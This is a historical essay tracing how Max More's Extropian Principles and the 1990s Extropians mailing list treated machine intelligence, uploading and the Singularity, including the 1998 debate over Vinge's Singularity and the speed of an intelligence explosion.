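# What the Extropian Principles said about machine intelligence, 1988–1998

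## What were the Extropian Principles, and when did intelligent technology enter them?

The Extropian Principles were a short statement of values by the philosopher Max More. He wrote them for the Extropians, a small and mostly American movement whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, above all ageing, death and the fixed powers of the brain. More published the first version in 1990, numbered revisions up to version 3.0 in 1998, and a further text in 2003. Each version consists of a handful of named principles with a few lines under each. From August 1992 at the latest, one of them was Intelligent Technology, the principle that people should use science and technology to overcome their natural limits.

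Extropians held most of their discussions on an email list. Several people who later became known for their views on superintelligent machines (minds much more capable than any human mind) argued there in the 1990s, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. The Principles were the closest thing Extropians had to a shared creed, though a loose one. More (1996) posted the then-current version of *The Extropian Principles* for newer subscribers and described its contents as attitudes that Extropians "hold in common to various degrees".

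### A magazine, a list and an institute

More grew up in Bristol under the name Max O'Connor, according to a cover story on the movement in The Observer (1995). He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. According to *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), he was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of the body at death in the hope of later revival. In 1988 he began a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, where he teamed up with another graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the pen name T.O. Morrow. James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, quotes him as saying that he took the surname More because his goal was "always to improve, never to be static".

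The two students founded a magazine, *Extropy*. Bell had coined the title word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of physical systems towards disorder. More intended it as a metaphor for the growth of intelligence, information, order and vitality rather than as a technical term, although version 2.6 of the Principles defines it as "a measure" of intelligence, information, energy and several other things. The first issue came out in August or September 1988, in fifty copies according to Goertzel. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page with the contents of nearly every issue, lists seventeen issues up to 1996. O'Connor's byline changed from Max T. O'Connor to Max More with issue 6.

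The Principles did not yet exist when the magazine started in 1988. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, dates the first version to 1990, and nothing with the Principles' title appears in the contents of issues 2 to 5. The Extropy Institute, the movement's organisation, later wrote that the Principles "first took shape in the late 1980s". That can be true of the ideas, some of which More and Bell were certainly expressing by then, even if no document existed.

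The Extropians list followed in 1991. Hughes wrote in 2002 that it had drawn thousands of subscribers over its first decade and that most self-described Extropians had never met another in person. Sources disagree on when the Institute was founded. José Luis Cordeiro, a former Institute director, writes in the Lifeboat Foundation's retrospective *The Principles of Extropy* that More and Bell founded it in 1990. Hughes gives 1992, and the magazine supports that date, since issue 9, from summer 1992, contains More's article "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches". The issue also contains version 2.0 of the Principles, so More published his first major revision just as the magazine and its readers were becoming an organisation with officers and members.

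### The vocabulary

Extropians wrote in a vocabulary of their own, and five of its terms come up constantly.

The Extropians' philosophy was a form of *transhumanism*. In 1990, More defined transhumanism as philosophies of life that aim to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human form through science and technology. One could be a transhumanist without being an Extropian. Telepolis' *From Human to Posthuman* describes the Extropians as the most organised of several groups.

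Transhumanists hope to become *posthumans*, beings descended or developed from humans but with far greater abilities. More described posthumans as free of disease and ageing, able to choose their bodily form, and much better at thinking than people are. He added that they would probably face other challenges.

*Intelligence augmentation* means raising the abilities of existing human minds with drugs, training, computers or implants, whereas artificial intelligence means building separate minds. Extropians generally wanted both but treated them as distinct. *Extropy Institute information* (More 1997), a sheet More sent to prospective members, lists augmenting intelligence and developing artificial intelligence as separate goals.

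*Uploading*, which means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer or another artificial body, blurs that line. It rests on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by how it responds to the senses and to other mental states, and how it drives behaviour. If functionalism is right, a mind could exist in any physical system that performs the same functions, whatever its material. More gives the example of gradually replacing a person's neurons with synthetic parts that maintain the same level of function. The same mind and personality might then persist in a body that is no longer biological.

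The *Singularity* is a time of change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. In *What is the Singularity?*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) tied it to the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. He argued that the human era would then be over and present models of reality would no longer predict anything. Hughes credits Vinge's essay with the idea, but More traces it further back, to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann that Ulam reported in 1958, and to I.J. Good's 1965 argument that work on AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

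### The versions and their dates

More issued the early versions on paper, and for years they stayed there. When a subscriber asked in 1997 for an electronic copy of an article from issue 5, More (1997) answered on the list that the issue was not yet on the net and offered printed copies for five dollars. Another subscriber later asked for the original Principles, and Harvey Newstrom, who went looking, found nothing older than 1992. Only in 2017 did an enthusiast, Deku-shrub (2017), in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, announce that he had pieced together most of the magazine's run. Newstrom's list of versions and the magazine's contents agree wherever they overlap, and between them they give this sequence:

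| Text | Date | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Extropian Declaration (a forerunner, without numbered principles) | 1989 or 1990 | *Extropy* 5 |
| First Extropian Principles | 1990 | *Extropy* 6 |
| Version 2.0 | Summer 1992 | *Extropy* 9 |
| Version 2.01 | 7 August 1992 | Later on a CD collection, *World Philosophy* |
| Version 2.5 | 1993 | *Extropy* 11 |
| Version 2.6 | 1995 or January 1996 | Extropians list (posted 25 July 1996) |
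| Version 3.0 | Autumn 1998 | Extropians list (first draft), then online |

Newstrom dates version 2.6 to 1995, while the copy that More posted to the list is dated January 1996. The gap may be a few weeks and is unimportant here. The date of version 3.0 matters more, because Hughes places it in 2000 and reads it partly as a response to events of 1999 and 2000. More's messages show that it was written in 1998. He asked the list for comments on a first draft on 4 September 1998, in *Extropian Principles 3.0: Please comment on new version draft*, and on 21 October he announced a near-final text with a last deadline at the end of that month. The finished version has a 1998 copyright line.

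### Machine intelligence before the Principles

*Extropy* covered artificial minds almost from the beginning. Issue 2 contains O'Connor's review of *Mind Children*, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and successors. In issue 4 Simon D. Levy began a series on neurocomputing, which uses networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In issue 5 he wrote about perceptrons, the earliest networks of this kind that could learn, and he went on to self-organising networks, artificial life and genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection). Six of the seven parts had run by the time version 2.0 appeared. O'Connor also wrote about human minds, discussing psychedelics and "mind expansion" in issue 3 and reviewing a book on smart pills in issue 7.

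Levy's titles in the table of contents show his topics but not his opinions, and they would suit a computing magazine. The Extropian Declaration does express an opinion. More (1999) reposted it to the list and recalled that he and Bell had written it "no later than 1990, maybe 1989". He had changed at least the byline, because the repost has his later name at the top where the magazine's contents have O'Connor.

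It is written as a memo to the universe. More and Bell "deny all limitations on our boundless wills" and list four: ignorance, the state, religion and death. They ask for more intelligence, power, liberty and life. They write that history has reached a turning point at which "artificial ultra-intelligence, nanotechnology, physical immortality" and other factors promise to transform every aspect of existence. (Nanotechnology here means engineering at the scale of molecules.) They hold each person responsible for preparing for that future and helping others understand it.

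The Declaration, which may be older than the Principles themselves, lists superintelligence first, ahead of immortality. More and Bell present it as a forecast. They do not urge anyone to build it, or ask what it might want or who would control it. They tell readers to prepare and to be optimistic, because optimism "can be self-fulfilling". More reminded mailing-list subscribers that he and Bell had written the Declaration in fun, and begged them not to complain about its lack of philosophical rigour, so it should not be given too much weight.

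Issue 6, in 1990, contained both the first Principles and More's essay "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy". Hughes quotes from the essay a definition of transhumanism that lists the sciences expected to change human life, including "artificial ultraintelligence". If he were right about the wording, the essay would be a second early source on AI. More himself, however, gives the 1990 definition as the one about the evolution of intelligent life, which names no particular technology, and *What Is Transhumanism?*, the introduction to a scholarly book on the movement, quotes that definition under the same year. The essay could have included both definitions, so its wording on AI remains uncertain. It is safer to conclude that by 1990 More was already treating science and technology as the means of going beyond the human, and that the Declaration is firmer evidence that he had named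 machine superintelligence.

### How the principle arrived

Technology as a means was thus central to More's thinking in 1990, but it seems not to have had its own principle. The evidence is a message of 7 August 1996, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, by Hal Finney, who had subscribed to the list since August 1991 and had been rereading some of its oldest posts. Finney (1996) found an early message from More about the Principles and noticed that two of the familiar ones, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order, "were not present". The early message did include Cooperative Diversity, a principle that had since disappeared.

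Finney thought that Cooperative Diversity was an earlier attempt at the idea behind Spontaneous Order, the principle in favour of decentralised and voluntary coordination. He wondered whether the earlier name was better, since everything that happens without a miracle, including government, is in some sense spontaneous. Between the two principles, More had published an essay on the theme, "Order Without Orderers", in issue 7. Finney mentioned no earlier version of Intelligent Technology, so it appears to have been new.

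This is one man's report of one old post. He did not give the post's date, list the remaining principles or quote any of them. The text he saw may have differed from the one in issue 6, and it could have covered technology under another heading. This evidence does not establish the exact wording of the 1990 Principles or of version 2.0, but it narrows the date. The mailing list began in 1991, so More was still circulating a set without Intelligent Technology in that year or later, and the principle had been added by 7 August 1992. It was most likely added in version 2.0, because version 2.01 followed within weeks and its number suggests only a minor revision.

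In a copy of version 2.01 on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, Intelligent Technology is the third principle, after Boundless Expansion and Self-Transformation and before Spontaneous Order. Its single sentence calls for "applying science and technology to transcend 'natural' limits", which it attributes to our biological heritage and our environment. More put the quotation marks around "natural", which fits his view that people owe no allegiance to human nature.

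The word "intelligent" in the heading "Intelligent Technology" most naturally refers to the user's intelligence. In the 1997 information sheet, More wrote of using technology "intelligently" to overcome human limits, and he counted psychology and philosophy as technology. A present-day reader may take the heading as a reference to AI, but the sentence doesn't support that reading.

Version 2.01 does mention minds under two earlier principles. Boundless Expansion begins with "seeking more intelligence, wisdom, and personal power", and Self-Transformation ends with "biological and neurological augmentation". Both describe improving the mind of someone who already exists. Augmentation and uploading fit this text easily because each would free a person from a biological limit. An artificial mind with its own goals fits less easily, except as a tool, because creating it would not by itself free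 its makers from their limits.

The "ultra-intelligence" of the Declaration does not appear here. The Institute later explained that the Principles do not specify "particular beliefs, technologies, or policies", and a statement of values has good reason to leave out forecasts that may prove wrong. This explains the omission only in part, because More did include "neurological augmentation", a way of improving people that comes close to being a specific technology.

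The sentence on technology changed little in the next revision, version 2.5 (1993). More wrote that technology should be applied "creatively" and added culture to biology and environment as a source of limits. This wording comes from the copy in Elaine Walker's *v2.5 vs v3.0* (2000), which she took from a 1994 multimedia file.

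## What did the Principles say about AI by 1996, and what did version 3.0 change?

By 1996 the Principles named artificial intelligence once, ninth in a list of fourteen technologies that More expected to transform human life. He also predicted that people would eventually merge with their intelligent machines, and he briefly mentioned uploading and the Singularity. In version 3.0 (1998) he kept AI in the list, rewrote the prediction so that the machines become part of people, and cut the mentions of uploading and the Singularity. He told the Extropians mailing list why he wanted a calmer style and why several principles needed new names, but in his messages from the drafting he gave no reason for any of the changes about machines.

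### The text by 1996

Version 2.6 kept the 1993 summary sentence on technology and the other four summaries unchanged. Two copies of version 2.5, Walker's and one on the Christian Transhumanist Association's wiki page *Principles of Extropy*, match the summaries in 2.6 word for word, except for capitals and typing errors in Walker's. The wiki page also has a mnemonic for the five principles, BEST DO IT SO: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order. Both copies contain only the summaries, so a comparison of the longer passages has to begin with 2.6.

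In that version More followed each summary with several paragraphs, and computers or artificial minds appear under four of the five headings. Under Self-Transformation he treated them mostly as aids to thought, listing computers and networks beside drugs, meditation and General Semantics (a 1930s system for reasoning more carefully about language). He expected "neural-computer integration" soon. He also named uploading as a long-term way to conquer death and biostasis, which includes cryonic suspension, as a stopgap. Under Spontaneous Order he gave artificial life and neurocomputation as examples of order that arises without a planner, and so used neural networks to support his case for free markets. Under Dynamic Optimism he wrote that some Extropians thought accelerating progress was leading to a Singularity.

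The fullest passage comes under Intelligent Technology. There, More described technology as an extension of human intellect and will, and encouraged the development of "ever more flexible, smart, responsive technology". People would co-evolve with these products of their minds and finally merge with them. Two paragraphs later, the list of fourteen technologies includes AI without comment, between fast electronic communications and neuroscience.

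More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, reworked much of this text. These are the passages that bear most directly on machines and on the enhancement of minds:

| Subject | Version 2.6 (1995 or January 1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of Intelligent Technology (2.6 wording identical to 2.5) | "Applying science and technology creatively to transcend 'natural' limits" | The same, plus technology as "an effective means towards the improvement of life" |
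| People and their machines | "finally merging with our intelligent technology" | "finally integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves" |
| Accelerating progress | "leading, in the eyes of some of us, to a Singularity" | No mention of a Singularity |
| Uploading | "migration of personality from biological bodies into superior embodiments" | No mention |
| Length of life | "immortality" | "indefinite life spans" |
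| Coming changes | "changes that we can use to vastly expand our opportunities" | "changes that will vastly expand our opportunities" |
| Caution | "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" | The same |
| Design of tools | No mention | "designing tools and technologies that suit us" |
| Conclusion | "self-programming, potentially immortal, unlimited individuals" | "not endorsements of particular technologies" |

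### From merging to integrating

The change from "merging" to "integrating" seems the most relevant to AI. "Merging" leaves open whether the person or the machine remains the main party, or whether either does. In the 1998 wording, the people remain and the machines become parts of them. That describes a brain implant well but uploading badly, because an uploaded person moves into the technology, and More removed uploading from the Principles in the same version. Two paragraphs later, he also asked for tools that suit people instead of forcing people to adapt to them. On this reading, he had moved from a joint future of humans and machines towards a future of enhanced humans.

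One clause is weak evidence for that interpretation. The words just before it, "integrating with them", are as symmetrical as "merging" and appear in both versions, as do "co-evolve" and "synthesis". Even in 2.6, the merger was supposed to increase our own abilities and freedom, so More had never proposed it for the machines' sake. His messages about the draft discuss titles, markets and a font size, but not this clause.

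The change was probably deliberate, since More (2003) kept the new wording in *Principles of Extropy*, the successor text numbered 3.11. It doesn't look like an attempt to polish the prose, because "integrating" now appears twice in one sentence. He evidently preferred the later version, but we can only guess why.

### Cuts and additions

In version 2.6, More wrote that technological and social development continue to accelerate, and that some thought this was leading to the Singularity. Version 3.0 removed the Singularity by ending the sentence at "accelerate".

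More removed uploading as part of a larger cut. The sentence on conquering death had also included biostasis, and he replaced all of it with a phrase about extending vitality. He had signed up for cryonic suspension himself, so he can hardly have cut biostasis for lack of interest. He took out the talk of defeating death, which happened to include the passage on minds in computers.

More also wrote a new conclusion. In the old one, he told readers that they would become transhuman by living according to the Principles, and could later turn themselves into posthumans, whom he portrayed as potentially immortal and able to reprogram themselves. Four of the new conclusion's five sentences are denials: the Principles are not rules, not final, not absolute truths and not endorsements of particular technologies. The last denial seems slightly at odds with the list of technologies, which had grown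 to fifteen. More could reply that he was forecasting which technologies would speed up change, not endorsing them.

Version 3.0 still mentions posthumans. Its introduction adds a sentence calling humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", which is stronger than anything in the introduction to 2.6. More seems to have meant that changed people would be the next stage, not replacements such as robots, because he goes straight on to "our move" to a transhuman or posthuman condition. The sentence alone would allow either reading.

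Version 3.0's statement that technology is a means and not an end mostly makes explicit what More had already said in 2.6, where he called science and technology "indispensable means." If this applies to AI, an artificial mind is worth building only for what it does for people. The request for tools that suit people is new. Its wording suggests annoyance at having to work the way a badly designed machine requires, rather than a modern worry about AI.

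The only kind of machine intelligence that More added in 1998 was "intelligent agents", which he included in both the list of enabling technologies and the aids to self-improvement. In the 1990s the term usually meant programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as searching or filtering the news, and the contents of issue 16 of *Extropy* in Reboil include items on intelligent assistants and information filters. More dropped General Semantics and fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) from the aids to self-improvement.

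AI itself was now tenth in a list of fifteen items, still without comment. In 2003 More dropped "artificial intelligence" from the list, kept intelligent agents, and added "instinctual computing systems". He had not stopped thinking about intelligent machines, because in the same text he gave three senses of the heading Intelligent Technology, including technology with an intelligence of its own.

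The reading list also suggests that version 3.0 did not retreat from the subject. Both versions list the same first ten titles, including *Mind Children*, Moravec's book about robots as humanity's successors. Further down, 3.0 adds several books on artificial minds, among them Maureen Caudill's *In Our Own Image*, on building an artificial person, and *The Mind's I* by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. It also lists Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, about the Singularity. More warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it, but these books cover artificial minds in far more detail than the Principles do.

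### Machines with goals of their own

More did not consider, in either version, a machine whose goals conflict with those of people. The dangers he named come from other people: coercion by the state, religious dogma, and experts who want to run society. In 3.0 he added warnings about "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and unintended consequences in complex systems, but both warnings are about government and social reform.

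More came closest to raising the problem when he wrote of careful and cautious development. That phrase was already in version 2.6, so it can't be a response to anything that happened between the two versions. He didn't explain what the care would involve, and in the same sentence he refused to "stifle evolutionary advancement". The forecast of co-evolution would have been a natural place to raise the problem, because species that evolve together are often enemies, as parasites and their hosts are, but More described only the friendly case.

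Artificial minds came up while subscribers were discussing the draft of 3.0, but nobody treated them as a serious danger. Dan Fabulich, who sent More some of the first comments, did not want to make self-ownership a principle because circumstances could make it obsolete. His example was a new kind of neural net that met supply and demand better than capitalism could, which he said he would support. More replied that the principle might indeed become obsolete "if we are absorbed by a virulent borg". The Borg, from *Star Trek*, are part-machine beings who force others into a collective mind. Apart from this image of forced merging with technology, nothing connects More's joke with the disappearance of "merging" from the text.

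### The reasons on record

More was thinking about version 3.0 within a month of posting 2.6 to the list, and he and the others mostly discussed how the text would strike outsiders. In July 1996 Lyle Burkhead asked what units extropy was supposed to be measured in. More conceded that "measure" might wrongly suggest a technical quantity and offered "the extent of a person's or a culture's" intelligence, vitality and so on. Version 3.0 changed the wording to "a system's", which would cover a machine as well as a person. More gave no sign of intending to include machines, and in 2003 he narrowed the phrase to "a living or organizational system's".

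In August, Eric Watt Forste warned More that the word "boundless" in Boundless Expansion let opponents accuse Extropians of boundless optimism, and More thought this was an excellent point. Forste was also wary of a proposed mnemonic that spelled "libido", since people elsewhere were already calling Extropians sex maniacs. In September, More decided to replace Spontaneous Order with a broader principle of Self-Ownership. He promised version 3.0 soon after an essay on the subject, but it took him two years.

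When the first draft went out on 4 September 1998, More said he wanted to communicate the Extropians' shared values accurately and clearly, and to tone the style down slightly so that it "feels more sober", without losing all of its original spirit. The draft's seven principles were Boundless Improvement, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order, Self-Ownership and Rational Thinking. Fabulich joked that their initials now made BIST DO IT SO SORT. More renamed or replaced four of the principles before he finished, but Intelligent Technology kept its name.

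Some of these changes have a recorded reason. Fabulich complained that he always had to explain what "Dynamic Optimism" meant. More at first defended the name, because "dynamic" is the opposite of "passive", but then suggested "Practical Optimism". More gave up "Self-Ownership" because it sounded like a political doctrine when he meant a psychological one, and the final name was "Self-Direction".

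Spontaneous Order caused a longer argument. Fabulich regarded markets as one technology among others and thought that a person who doubted them could still be an Extropian. More answered that markets in his sense need not use money, so they were far too general to count as a particular technology. He had wanted to keep an explicit preference for markets because it set Extropians apart from other transhumanists. But on 21 October he announced that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order and that he had written a new conclusion. He didn't say why. The new conclusion denies that the Principles endorse particular technologies. This denial may be partly a response to Fabulich, and if so, it came out of a dispute about markets, not about AI.

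The two principles added in version 3.0, Rational Thinking and Self-Direction, say little new about machines. Much of their text comes from earlier versions. The paragraph on reason that opened Self-Transformation in 2.6 now opens Rational Thinking, and More moved the paragraphs on self-experimentation and coercion to Self-Direction.

The reasons for the cuts that matter here have to be inferred from the two general aims. Immortality, uploading and self-programming posthumans were among the claims most likely to put off newcomers, so a writer who wanted to sound more sober would look at those first. The Singularity sentence also attributed the belief to only "some of us", so it did not belong in a statement of shared values. It appeared in a principle that criticised people for waiting for an outside force to solve their problems, and some readers might have seen a Singularity as such a force.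 Subscribers including Finney (1998) were debating the Singularity on the list that same September, so loss of interest is a poor explanation for the cuts.

Sobriety doesn't explain all the changes, though. More had begun to moderate his language before version 2.6, since "personal power" in the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of version 2.01 had become "effectiveness" by 1993. In version 3.0 he sometimes made his language stronger. Where he had written that people "can use" changes to expand their opportunities, he now wrote that the changes "will" expand them. He also kept the slogan "Forward! Upward! Outward!"

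At the end of version 3.0, More thanked ten people in particular for comments on the drafts, including Fabulich and Bostrom. Hanson and Yudkowsky are not on the list, but More did not claim it was complete, and he did not record who suggested what.

### Walker's complaint

Some subscribers already missed the old text before the new one existed. In the thread that More had opened for comments, Joe Jenkins remembered liking one of the earliest versions best and asked how one could avoid "over editing". Another subscriber suspected a shift and wanted to compare the old and new versions. He or she asked for the original Principles, and Newstrom answered the request.

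In October 2000, Elaine Walker compared the new text with her 1994 copy of version 2.5 and found that the three principles she had been chanting for years, Boundless Expansion, Dynamic Optimism and Spontaneous Order, were gone. She thought the new text was more practical and "politically correct" but less dynamic, and she missed the old version's "GRIT". She wrote that practical optimism would not get anyone into space, which was the focus of her life. The new phrase "emotional and psychological refinement" made her think of a brainwashing cult. She also complained that Spontaneous Order had turned into three dull principles, although much of their text came from Self-Transformation.

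Her message is good evidence that an attentive reader could notice the change in tone More had wanted, but it is no evidence that anyone saw a change of position on AI. She wrote the new sentence about technology as a means in capitals, as she did with other alterations, but did not comment on it. She compared only the summaries, which had never mentioned uploading, the Singularity or merging with machines. Yudkowsky replied about two hours later that he didn't know whether she was right about More's Principles, and invited her to look at a set of his own.

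More kept the calmer style in version 3.11. Intelligent Technology now began with the newer idea, "designing and managing technologies" as means to a better life, followed by overcoming "natural" qualities, which he limited to harmful and confining ones.

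## What did More and the mailing list expect of superintelligent machines?

More expected machines to reach human-level intelligence at some point, but he doubted that they would then quickly go far beyond it or suddenly transform the world. He explained why in 1998, in a debate about Vinge's Singularity that moved to the Extropians list just as he was asking subscribers for comments on version 3.0 of the Principles. Others on the list disagreed with him and with each other, mostly about how fast change would happen. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could take less than a second, whereas Hanson saw little reason to expect growth faster than the historical trend. A few of them also discussed machines that might destroy humanity.

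### Putting dates on the future

Issue 15 of *Extropy*, from 1995, contains a feature called "Future Forecasts", in which contributors gave their best estimates of when various technologies would arrive. Reboil lists seven contributors: More, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the computer scientists Nick Szabo and Mark Miller, the futurist FM-2030, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, and Stephen Bridge of Alcor. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, picks out two of the subjects, indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that would consume asteroids and copy themselves. Neither existed by late 2026. The asteroid eater forecast is partly about machine intelligence, because such a machine would have to work with nobody nearby to repair or correct it, but the machine wouldn't need to be smarter than humans.

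Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and argued that superintelligence would come in the first third of the 21st century. Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", though he called this a target and not a prediction. In an October 1998 post, one list member expected several lines of progress to meet in about 2025, or by 2005 if a single breakthrough was enough.

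Nothing of the kind happened in 2005. Vinge's and Bostrom's periods run to 2030 and about 2033, so it is too early to call them wrong, and AI has advanced so far by late 2026 that neither range looks foolish. The host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who met More through the list in the late 1990s, used to find that era's timelines unrealistically optimistic but has become much more hopeful about rapid progress because of recent AI.

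Some subscribers distrusted predicted dates altogether. In December 1996 Gregory Sullivan, in *PREDICTION*, discussed an article of forecasts by a writer named Stine and called it a "good move" to leave the date off a picture of a lunar colony. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered what would happen if people learned to upload themselves before they could build human-level AI. He expected cheap copying of minds to push wages down while total wealth rose.

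### Vinge's argument

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Drexler, Moravec and Good were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to the commentaries, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

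In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that accelerating technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than any human. He thought computers might "wake up", but superhuman intelligence could also emerge from large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, because only one has to work.

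Vinge argued that more intelligent beings make progress faster because they can simulate the world instead of waiting for events, and computers can run simulations much faster than brains can. Such beings could also design still more intelligent successors, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge therefore expected a runaway process that might take a month or two, or even a day or two, rather than the century others imagined. People would understand the resulting world about as well as goldfish understand ours.

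In the debate Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and the progress that follows would be harder to understand than any in the past, in kind and not just in degree. He also denied that anything would become infinite, even though the mathematical term "singularity" suggests it. Neither claim was about speed, which Hanson most wanted to examine. On 16 September Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle"). He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans, and that Vinge would not elaborate or defend his dramatic opinions about timing.

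### More's surge

More had "no doubt" that human-level AI was possible, but considerable doubt that superintelligence would follow from it. Vinge had found the opposite pattern in most people, who were reluctant to accept that human-level AI was possible but readily agreed that it would lead to superintelligence.

He granted that engineers could easily speed up a human-level machine, but he argued that a very fast mind is not necessarily a deep one. He borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast and still cannot play chess. A speeded-up human mind would have an ordinary human imagination and an ordinary ability to follow long chains of reasoning. It would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and depend on the cooperation of slower minds. A few such minds would make little difference, and even millions of them working together on science and technology would bring "impressively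 swift improvements" but no sudden break.

More also saw no reason why these minds should quickly discover how to build better ones. They might prefer other work. Even if they didn't, humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. A machine that thinks faster than one researcher has little advantage over a community of researchers who divide up the problem. More thought researchers still needed fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that great improvements could take years, decades or even centuries. But he accepted that superintelligent minds, once they existed, would find the next step easier than we find ours.

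The comparison with human scientists is the weakest part of this argument. Unlike a cognitive scientist, a program could in principle copy itself, or edit its own code and test the result the same afternoon. More allowed for millions of fast minds, so he had considered copying, but he said nothing about how little time and effort experiments on software might take. His point about waiting for results applies much better to chemistry or medicine than to a program working to improve a program.

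More also expected the world to change gradually even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, because it would need money and the help of people, companies and other machines. Without advanced nanotechnology and robotics, it would have to wait for slow physical work. It would also mostly have to keep pace with the large organisations that made up the economy. He pointed to office computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity visibly improved, because companies first had to reorganise their work around them. He wrote that computer scientists are more likely than economists to imagine an overnight transformation.

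More said that the pace of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and that a single one would hardly speed up the economy. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from "a better integration of human and machine", in which case it could spread quickly and change would be faster. He therefore concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." By a surge he meant progress that accelerates beyond anything people are used to but stays well short of a vertical curve.

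In his reply, Vinge largely passed over the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence and described a future in which nobody achieves even human-level AI. He called the obstacle Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) Under the Counterpoint, the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every tenfold increase in hardware adds the same fixed amount. Large systems would keep failing because nobody could manage their complexity. Vinge proposed a test of which future was coming. If programmers kept to conventional software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came to rely on unpredictable, biological methods, and people described them in animal terms ten or fifteen years later, the Singularity was probably coming.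 The test proved to be a good one, since neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming rule by rule, took over much of AI from about 2012.

Vinge repeated that he expected the change to be very fast, though he hoped for a slow transition, which he said would be much safer. He did not directly answer More's argument that economic constraints would slow the change. But Benford, like More, expected the new minds to depend on ordinary people for physical power, and Vinge had told him that the minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. If so, More's case for a surge would be much weaker.

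More had posted his first draft of version 3.0 two days before the open discussion began. The commentaries preceded that discussion, so he must have written his at about the same time as the draft. He and other subscribers were considering both the draft and the debate that month, but the dates don't show that one caused the other. His doubts would have given him a reason to drop the sentence about a Singularity from the Principles, though that sentence had never committed him to believing in one. The path he described as most likely in the debate fits the 1998 wording about integrating intelligent technology "into ourselves". He was still writing about the Singularity in 2025, when he published essays called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*.

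### Would improvement speed up or get harder?

Yudkowsky had put intelligence ahead of other technologies for some time. On 28 November 1996, he wrote in *Nanotechnology* to someone *Fortune* had interviewed that enhancing intelligence was far more powerful than nanotechnology. In his 1998 commentary, he predicted that a "seed" AI, a program able to improve itself, could start well below human level and complete its rise in a fraction of a second.

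On the list, Hanson discussed an older calculation of Yudkowsky's, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The calculation assumes that human-level computers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster hardware, they complete the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months, and the next in three months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so in theory the speed becomes infinite after four years.

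The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years. Hanson thought improvement does get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Factory workers' productivity rises more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the 20th century without accelerating. Computers made engineers far more capable, yet Moore's Law did not speed up, because "their design tasks got harder". Hanson also doubted that hiring twice as many computer researchers would halve the doubling time.

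Yudkowsky answered on 18 September that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, not a technical argument. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and the history of unimproved humans is no longer a guide. This is a fair objection to Hanson's evidence, because nearly all of it comes from a time when tools changed but brains stayed much the same. The objection shows that the past may mislead, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. Here Yudkowsky relied on his own judgement. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that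 the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Finney took a position between them. In a post of 7 September he suggested that computers had not yet sped up progress much because the world still had too little computing power to matter. In a few decades, he wrote, it would exceed the combined power of all human brains. If programs could by then solve problems as well as people do, the world's capacity to solve them might grow a thousandfold and later a billionfold. Hanson called this a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that it might mean a doubling about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Even that would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

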